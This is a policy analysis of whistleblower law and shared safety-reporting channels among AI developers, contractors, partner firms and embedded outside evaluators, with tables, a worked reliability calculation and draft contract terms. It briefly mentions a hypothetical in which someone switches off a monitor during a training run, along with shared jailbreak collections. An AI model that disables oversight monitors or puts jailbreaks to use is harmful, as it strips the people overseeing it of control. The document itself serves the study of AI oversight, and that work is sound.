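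AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notice of employees' rights that the act requires. OpenAI may provide them anyway. It goes further than the act by letting everyone the policy covers use the anonymous line.

The act is weak for partnerships because it covers only employees. It protects a developer's own staff when they test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but not a tester from an outside firm who does the same job. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition of "employee" that included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of a model.

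Another California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law to a government agency, or to someone at their employer with authority over them or over the problem. If the tutor company were in California, the engineer could use this statute against their employer if the missing filter broke a law, but not if it broke only the developer's terms. The statute doesn't list other companies among the protected recipients, so calling the developer would be riskier than complaining to a regulator.

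### US federal law

Contractors' staff have some federal protection when the concern involves fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of private contractors that serve public companies. The plaintiffs, Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, worked for private companies that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds. If the Act had protected only the funds' own employees, it would have protected nobody, because the funds had public investors but no employees.

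Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenting justices, warned that the ruling might let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who happened to work for a public company. The majority did not settle how far the protection extends, and lower courts have since set some limits. Later in 2014, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by a contractor's employee who had reported his employer for overcharging Merck. The court reasoned that he had not reported fraud by Merck against its shareholders.

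A labeller for a listed AI company would therefore have the best case if they reported that the company had misled investors about its safety tests. The ruling would help less if they reported only that the model was dangerous. It protects contractors' staff from their own employer, so it does not clearly stop a client from asking for someone's removal, as Bechtel did at Hanford. The ruling could soon cover more people, since Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes AI companies preparing for potentially major stock market listings.

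The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the remaining gap. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that could allow someone to steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who reports such a danger would not need to show that anyone had broken a law. According to AIWI, Congress had not enacted the bill by late January 2026. Until this bill or a similar one becomes law, a contractor who reports a safety concern has legal protection only if the concern also involves fraud, a breach of contract with the government or some other matter that an existing law covers.

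### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, suits partnerships much better. It protects employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, along with anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers information about breaches in "another organisation" that the person has dealt with through work. The engineer at the tutor company could therefore report the developer, and a developer's employee could report the tutor company.

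Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. They have to open the channel to their own workers, but opening it to suppliers' or customers' staff is optional, so a developer can lawfully turn the tutor engineer away. The engineer can go directly to a national authority, which may be the only formal option if the tutor company has fewer than 50 workers and no channel.

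The directive allows companies with 50 to 249 workers to share resources for receiving and investigating reports, but each company remains responsible for confidentiality, feedback and addressing the breach. This isn't limited to companies in the same group, so two AI firms of this size that work together could also receive reports jointly. Larger companies need their own channels, though they can hire an outside operator to run them. The European Commission has said that a single channel at a parent company is not enough for its large subsidiaries, but some countries, including Germany, are more flexible.

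The directive's definition of retaliation includes blacklisting someone across an industry and ending a contract for goods or services early. Contractors described these threats to Widder and colleagues, and US employment law often doesn't cover them. Under the directive, once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, whoever caused the harm has to prove that they acted for other reasons.

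The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. Someone at a company that deploys a model can use the tool to report that the developer is not meeting its obligations, without going through either company. Once the act's rules on high-risk systems apply, companies that use those systems will also have to tell the provider about serious incidents. That duty falls on the company, but an engineer can cite it to a manager who is reluctant to report an incident.

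EU law still has a large gap for disagreements over risk because it protects only reports of suspected breaches of specified EU laws. To be protected, an engineer who thinks a working filter is too weak has to connect that opinion to a rule on something like product safety or consumer protection. Public statements get narrower protection. According to OpenAI's EU appendix, they may qualify if earlier reports went unanswered, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authority might lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. The appendix also extends OpenAI's protections to contractors, subcontractors and suppliers where EU law requires it, so a labeller in Dublin may have rights that a labeller in Nairobi working on the same model does not.

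### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators could be good people to tell when a manager has rejected an employee's concern, because they understand the technology and have a different employer. Whether telling them helps depends largely on what they are allowed to do with the information under their agreements.

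Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) described embedded evaluators who would speak directly to employees, check that the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture's investment isn't equity, but people may still ask how freely it can criticise a partner in a project of that size.

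Publication was the harder issue. Both developers had publicly endorsed editorial independence, but Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

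Anthropic cannot veto the reports of METR's six embedded staff, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's November 5 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of how redaction works. For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but publicly disagreed on another point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

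OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives further terms from Apollo. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment.

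| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Own reports, with no company veto | Two reports | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
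| What it can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings (November review) | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise, but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

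Under one of its conditions, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor during a training run. Apollo can report the gap, subject to redaction, if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of a public report, but it also gives employees who raise a concern good reason to point Apollo to a record before the pilot ends.

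Transluce has a more direct route to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than OpenAI's own staff seem to have. AIWI found no direct route to the committee in OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy for people who disagree with the outcome of a review. Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly, and it can take disputes over access or redactions from its contact to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. However, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to avoid offending the company.

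Outside evaluators may be unable to warn other companies about a flaw they find in a model. Transluce's published terms cover what it can tell OpenAI, the committee and the public, but not whether it can warn a company that is building a product on the model. Transluce also cannot publish a flaw in a model that OpenAI has not released, so a partner with early access would depend on OpenAI for the warning. Reuters also reported that the companies were discussing a ban on evaluators working at two developers at once. The ban would protect trade secrets, but evaluators are the people best placed to notice a flaw that two companies' models share, and each would see only one company's models at a time.

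### What four people can count on

The answers below assume a large developer in California. The EU entries apply only to suspected breaches of the laws that the directive covers, and those that mention an employer's reply apply only to employers with at least 50 workers. In the US, people are usually protected from retaliation by their own employer only if they report a breach of law or, if they are employees covered by SB 53, a catastrophic risk.

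| Person | Where they may report | Who must answer | Who may not retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Manager, compliance team or anonymous line; a public authority | California: the developer, monthly, if the employee works on critical safety risks. EU: the employer, within about three months | The developer |
| Contractor's worker, such as a labeller | Own employer; the developer, if its policy allows this, as OpenAI's does; a public authority | US: nobody under SB 53, though OpenAI promises a review. EU: own employer | US: own employer, for some reports; the developer mostly by its own promise. EU: both |
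| Partner's engineer, such as the tutor engineer | Own employer; any public safety address at the developer; a public authority | US: nobody at the developer. EU: own employer, or the authority | US: own employer, for some reports. EU: both |
| Embedded evaluator | Own organisation; a contact at the developer; for Transluce, OpenAI's executives and board committee; the public, after redactions | Whoever the agreement names, with no published deadline for a reply | US: own employer, for some reports; the developer only as the agreement provides. EU: both |

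## Designs for a shared escalation channel compared

Partner firms can choose among at least six designs for escalating safety concerns. They can keep separate channels, open their channels to each other's staff, set up a joint review board that can stop a release, write a duty to forward concerns into the contract, pay an independent intake body to serve several firms, or send people straight to a regulator. No published trial appears to have compared these designs in AI companies, so any comparison has to rely on hotline records, evidence from other industries and a few well-documented cases.

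### The missing filter under each design

Suppose the tutor engineer discovers the missing filter on a Wednesday and the school contract starts the following Monday.

With separate channels, the engineer can report the fault inside the tutor company, where someone senior may side with the manager. The developer finds out only if it has a reporting address for outsiders and the engineer finds it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no channel for reporting security flaws. Harmful output, which a missing filter would cause, was in scope only 45% of the time. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that even among researchers who look for flaws in AI systems, many did not know how to report them to OpenAI or Anthropic.

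With shared access, the engineer can file a report in the developer's own system on Wednesday evening, and the developer's safety staff can call on Thursday. They can suspend the tutor before Monday, and they have less to lose than the tutor company if the school contract falls through. However, someone at the developer might expose the engineer by phoning the head of the tutor company to ask who they are.

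A joint review board would have helped most six weeks earlier, when it could have checked the update that broke the filter, but only if its rules counted a change to a safeguard as a release. Now the engineer has to get the problem onto the agenda of a meeting that may be weeks away. If the board does meet in time, it could postpone the school launch and leave a version for teachers running. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* includes the option of delaying certain actions until a company complies in key areas. But a large developer can't sit on a board with every small customer. This design suits firms that build a system together, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they set up their Deployment Safety Board.

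Under a duty to forward, the engineer only has to tell the manager, and the tutor company must then tell the developer by a deadline. The American rule for nuclear suppliers gives those that cannot assess a fault five working days to pass it on. If that period started on Wednesday, the warning could reach the developer two days after the schoolchildren start using the tutor, so a product already in use needs a shorter deadline. The manager could still keep quiet, but that would breach the company's contract as well as delay a repair.

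An independent intake body, like Britain's CIRAS, would have an analyst interview the engineer and send both companies a report without the engineer's name. So few people can read the filter's logs that details from them could identify the engineer, so the analyst should ask the engineer which details to send. The analyst couldn't switch the filter on but could write again on Friday, and a manager may find that harder to ignore than a colleague's email.

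A regulator could fine the tutor company only if the missing filter breaks a law, and would be unlikely to do so by Monday. The most useful effect could come before anyone files a complaint, because a manager who knows that the engineer can legally write to a regulator might repair the filter over the weekend.

### How the designs compare

The table gives a judgement for each design, with the strength of the evidence in brackets. "Good" means laws or records that cover many organisations, "fair" means data or rules from another field, and "thin" means a few cases or reasoning alone.

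| Design | Reach | Independence | Authority | Protection | Feedback | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | Low (fair) | Low (fair) | Medium (thin) | Low (fair) | Low (fair) | Low (thin) |
| Shared access | Medium (fair) | Medium (thin) | Medium (thin) | Low (thin) | Medium (thin) | Low (thin) |
| Joint review board | Low (thin) | Low (fair) | High (thin) | Low (thin) | Low (thin) | Low (thin) |
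| Duty to forward | High (fair) | Low (thin) | Medium (fair) | Medium (thin) | High (fair) | Medium (fair) |
| Independent intake body | High (fair) | High (fair) | Low (good) | Medium (fair) | High (fair) | Medium (thin) |
| Regulator | Medium (good) | High (good) | Medium (good) | Medium (good) | Low (fair) | High (good) |

The judgements on reach rest mostly on fraud and hotline data. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by an association of fraud examiners, found that 55% of tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. A company that takes reports only from its own staff would miss many of the tips from outsiders. Outsiders' share is well above the 10.8% in NAVEX's hotline records, perhaps because those include many complaints about office behaviour, which outsiders seldom see.

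Formal channels also miss most of what employees report. According to the Ethics Resource Center (2010), only three in 100 reports of internal misconduct went to a company hotline. A duty to forward can cover the other 97 if it applies to whatever people tell their managers, so it scores high on reach. The figure is old and concerns misconduct rather than safety, but the tutor engineer also went to a manager first. A joint board has little reach unless staff can bring concerns to it directly. OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's test in India only because an employee took one of them aside.

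An independent body can be open to a whole industry, as CIRAS is, though CIRAS receives few reports. Who can go to a regulator depends on the law. EU law covers suppliers' staff, while US law leaves out most disagreements over AI risk. It is hard to tell how often partners' staff go to regulators, even in the nuclear industry, because the NRC's count of allegations from people on site combines those from employees, contractors and anonymous sources.

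The best evidence on independence comes from research on audit committees, the groups of board members who oversee a company's accounts. These committees were especially likely to neglect anonymous allegations that threatened directors' reputations, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010). Members of a joint board who had already approved a release would be in a similar position. Hiring an outside phone operator does not solve this, since Soltes found that more than 90% of firms outsourced their hotlines but the reports still went back to the company for a decision. CIRAS scores higher because its own analysts judge whether a company's reply is good enough.

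A joint board has the most formal authority because it can refuse a release, but the test in India showed that it has no such power in practice if one partner can switch the model on alone. With separate or shared channels, the recipient can usually act on its own product, and a developer can suspend a customer. A duty to forward adds the threat of a breach-of-contract claim, which is credible between large companies but less so when a small labelling firm would have to sue its main client. CIRAS and NASA cannot compel anyone to fix a hazard, though a regulator can if someone has broken a law.

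Shared access scores low on protection largely because of a case at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, which the regulator, the NRC, described in *St. Lucie Plant* (2019). The contractor Framatome employed a part-time supervisor to lead its refuelling team there and planned to give him the same job at another plant, Turkey Point. On March 13, 2017, he used the reporting system of the plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, to raise a concern about a rule that made Framatome's staff wear several radiation badges. The next day, a regional vice president at Florida Power & Light emailed the text to a Framatome vice president and followed up by phone. Framatome's vice president ordered the Turkey Point assignment cancelled that day. The supervisor, who was paid only when he worked, found out on March 16.

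Both companies denied retaliating and gave business reasons. The NRC didn't believe them, partly because the supervisor's colleagues at both firms spoke highly of him and the refuelling had been the plant's shortest in many years. It proposed a $232,000 fine. The NRC (2019) also barred the owner's executive from licensed work for five years and concluded that Framatome had played a minor role. The law therefore worked, but enforcement took two and a half years, and the supervisor had used the client's system as intended.

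The fine may not have changed the St. Lucie plant much. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*, 79% of the concerns the NRC received in 2024 about a chilling effect, meaning that staff were afraid to raise safety issues, came from one region, and 30% of those were about St. Lucie. The plant thus accounted for nearly a quarter of the total, and the NRC substantiated the allegations about its operations department. Alternatively, workers there may have reported more concerns because they had learned that the regulator would listen.

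Removing the reporter's name, as CIRAS does, might have prevented the phone call between the two vice presidents, unless the subject of the concern identified him. Because of that risk, an independent body gets only a medium score. A contract can forbid a company from retaliating against a reporter at a partner's request, but there are no data on whether such terms work.

CIRAS also provides the best evidence on feedback, since it passes on companies' replies and most reporters say they would use it again. The duty to forward scores high on feedback only if it includes a duty to answer, much as drug safety agreements often include checks that the partner received each case. Regulators are slower to respond. For example, whistleblowers wait a long time for SEC awards.

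There is very little evidence on how long these channels last. Access to a partner's system normally ends with the contract, and a joint board can stop meeting without anyone announcing it. An independent body can outlive any one partnership, but its members can leave, as Amtrak's unions left the railway scheme during a dispute. Under the nuclear rules, suppliers can have duties that last for years after delivery. A regulator remains in place whatever happens to the contract, although its priorities and budget may change.

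No design scores well on every criterion. The duty to forward and the independent body complement each other best, since the duty covers concerns that would otherwise stop with a manager, and the independent body helps when the manager is the problem. Neither can force a fix, so people also need a way to reach a regulator.

### An illustrative calculation

The value of a second route depends on how it fails. A concern has to pass six steps, from someone noticing the hazard to someone acting on it, not counting whether the reporter hears back. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the concerns that reach each step pass it. Then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, pass all six.

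Now suppose the concern also has to pass two handovers, from the tutor company to the developer's account manager and from the account manager to an engineer, and each has a 60% chance of success. This lowers the 26% chance to 9% (0.26 × 0.6 × 0.6). Adding a second route with a 26% chance would raise the total to 33% (1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.26)), if the two routes fail independently.

| Arrangement | Concerns that lead to a fix |
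|---|---|
| Six steps, no handovers | 26% |
| Six steps and two handovers at 60% | 9% |
| Six steps and two handovers at 90% | 21% |
| Two handovers at 60%, plus an independent second route | 33% |
| The same two routes, if the first succeeds only when the second would have | 26% |

Most of the gain from a second route comes from avoiding the handovers. Keeping the old route alongside it adds at most seven percentage points if failures are independent. Making the handovers more reliable therefore achieves much of the same gain and may be cheaper.

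In practice, two reporting routes are often not independent. Both start with the same engineer, who has to notice the fault and may have signed an agreement that seems to forbid reporting it to anyone. Both may end with the same executive, who has already decided to go ahead. Each recipient may also assume that the other is handling the report, in which case adding the second route makes the first less effective.

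The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a similar warning about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra guards can share a weakness with the existing ones, leave the work to each other, or make managers feel safe enough to take more risks. But Bunn points out in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these arguments only show that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit. It makes sense for a second reporting route to differ from the first in who employs the recipient, which contract applies and which executive hears the case.

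### Proposals for sharing flaws among AI firms

Several projects already try to get flaw reports to more than one AI company. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw, so anyone who found a flaw had to fill in a separate form for each company.

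Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, a single open-source form with six required fields. Reporters state whether the flaw has caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. The software suggests recipients based on which models the flaw affects, and the reporter chooses whether to send the report to developers, security agencies or incident databases. It does not store reports by default, so a person can write and download one without giving a name. Some of the organisations the researchers consulted have agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

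*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would let organisations subscribe to reports by subject. For example, Meta could receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity. A toymaker that builds on Llama could presumably subscribe too, and would then learn about flaws that nobody had thought to report to it.

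Both ideas mainly make it easier to find the right recipient. In the illustrative calculation, if everyone found a recipient, the share of concerns that lead to a fix would rise from 9% to 12%. The forms don't protect the reporter's job or oblige anyone to answer. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up the response. They also postpone extending it to flaws that spread through the supply chain, which many partner firms need most.

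The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement already in use. In March 2025, its six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information voluntarily about three subjects. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to improve their safeguards or test their models.

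Members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum credits its information-sharing agreement with concrete improvements at member firms but does not say how many reports members exchanged or how quickly they acted on them. A comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

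The agreement is between companies, so an OpenAI employee whose manager decides not to share a flaw has no evident right to take it to the Forum. Deployers, labelling firms and most other partners are not members, and the Forum plans to expand first to other frontier developers. Members might hear about a new way to get past children's filters, but probably not about one tutor company that left its filter off.

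The Forum also warns against arrangements in which sharing information triggers a legal duty to report it to a government, because companies would then share less. This argument is fair for early hints and near misses but weaker when a known hazard already affects the public, since that is when a regulator most needs to know.

### Contract terms in plain words

Two partners could put much of this into their own contract without waiting for a law or an industry scheme. Lawyers would have to adapt the wording to local law, but the terms could be as simple as these:

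| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Named recipients | Each firm names a safety lead and a deputy who do not work in sales or on the product. Anyone who works on the product, for either firm or a subcontractor, may contact any of these four people. |
| Clock | A manager who learns of a possible hazard tells both safety leads within one working day, in the reporter's own words, and gives the reporter's name only with permission. The firm that can fix the hazard replies within three working days with a fix, a dated plan or a refusal with reasons. If people are already using the product, each limit is 24 hours. |
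| Retaliation | Neither firm may ask the other to remove someone who has raised a safety concern in the past 12 months, or agree to such a request, unless a reviewer outside the project approves it in writing. |
| Confidentiality | No agreement stops anyone from telling the safety leads, the intake body or a public authority about a possible hazard. Nobody needs permission. |
| Deadlock | If the safety leads disagree, either may ask an outside expert, whom both firms chose when they signed, to decide within five working days. Until then, the safer setting stays on. |
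| After the contract | The duties to warn, to answer and not to retaliate last for as long as anyone uses the product, and for at least five years. A firm that sells the product makes the buyer accept them. |
| Test reports | Twice a year, an outside tester sends a harmless invented concern through each route. Both firms see how long it took to reach someone who could act, and what that person did. |

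Under these terms, the developer would know about the missing filter by Thursday and would have to answer by Friday, before the school contract starts. If the tutor company refused to switch the filter on, the deadlock term would require the company to turn it on and leave it on until the expert decided.

The retaliation term covers any request to remove someone within a year of a report, whatever the motive, because motives are hard to prove. The timing is easy to check. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the Department of Energy had taken little or no action against contractors whose staff were afraid to speak up, partly because it had not clearly defined what counted as evidence. Department officials also gave the example of a subcontractor who lost their position after reporting safety concerns. After the St. Lucie case, Florida Power & Light planned a similar remedy, a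 board to review certain employment decisions about contractors' staff.

Some of the other terms follow the US nuclear rules on faulty parts, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977). Suppliers must keep copies of their warnings for five years and a list of each part's buyers for ten. An AI developer with a similar list of each model version's users could warn them all within hours. Under the nuclear rules, reports to the regulator must also name whoever is responsible for the repair, and purchase contracts must state that the rules apply. Partner firms could likewise require every subcontract to repeat their terms, so that a labeller two companies away from the developer knows whom to call.

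A test should follow the invented concern through to a decision. Most firms in Soltes's experiment replied promptly, but a reply does not show that anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, whose hotline took more than seven calls over two years about what turned out to be one fraud. Nobody investigated the calls properly. The fraud cost over $100,000, and the manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if someone had investigated the first call. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) makes the same distinction for software flaws, noting that researchers have to measure delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and repair separately.

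These terms have two weaknesses. The engineer isn't a party to the contract and may be unable to enforce it, so the contract should expressly give reporters the right to sue over retaliation. Small firms also rarely negotiate with large developers, so for them the terms would have to be part of the developer's standard conditions. The developer will probably change those only if regulators or its biggest customers insist.

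### Objections and replies

Companies reasonably worry that a shared channel will leak trade secrets or help attackers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

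A warning usually needs far less information than an audit. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and the location. None of that reveals how the developer trained the model. For more sensitive cases, firms can limit who opens a report, record each time someone does, and keep the technical evidence at the company where it arose. A confidentiality clause that bans all contact reduces safety much more than these precautions do.

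A flood of weak reports is harder to prevent, particularly now that AI can write them. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how models identify possible flaws at machine speed, while the software's maintainers still have to reconstruct the conditions and work out whether each flaw is real. Even without AI, a couple of people can flood a large agency with reports, as the SEC's two prolific senders did. The Frontier Model Forum adds that broad definitions of an incident can bury serious reports.

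Partner firms know who works on their product, so they can give those people a separate reporting route and leave everyone else to use the public address. If partners' staff sent 500 reports a month and each took 20 minutes to screen, the work would take about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. A large developer can easily afford that, but a ten-person company can't and would do better to share an intake body with others. Neither should limit how many concerns one person may raise, since the most persistent reporter may also be the best informed.

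Competition law is a more serious obstacle between rivals than between a developer and its customer. Rivals that discuss prices or launch dates risk breaking the law, and an agreement between them to hold back a product could look like an agreement to limit supply. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and experts to settle what members could share. The Forum says its system complies with competition law, though that is its own assessment.

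Two firms can reduce the risk of breaching competition law by sharing facts about hazards but not prices, customers or release plans. An independent intake body can pass on a warning without revealing anything else about the company it came from. Joint boards need the most care, because their members have to discuss releases and the two companies may also sell competing products, as Microsoft and OpenAI do. A lawyer should help design the channel, but competition law is a poor reason for not telling a customer that its filter is broken.

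A shared channel can also blur accountability. If four people receive a report, each may leave it to the other three. Nuclear regulation avoids this by keeping the plant owner responsible, and the NRC stressed that fining contractors directly would not change that. The NRC does consider the owner's conduct, including its relationship with the contractor, whether its oversight was reasonable, and its attempts to investigate and resolve the matter (NRC, 1996). Partner firms could similarly make one person responsible for each concern until someone at the other firm accepts it in writing.

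Finally, a partner could use a veto for commercial ends, for example by raising a vague safety concern to delay a competing product. There are no figures on how often this happens. In the dispute over India, the problem was instead that Microsoft went ahead without approval. But a company that fears misuse will resist giving anyone a veto, so the power needs limits. The rules could require whoever objects to describe the hazard in writing and say what evidence would settle the matter. The hold could then expire after five working days unless the outside expert extends it. A partner that repeatedly blocks releases for reasons the expert rejects would build up an embarrassing record, which the other firm could use to renegotiate the contract.
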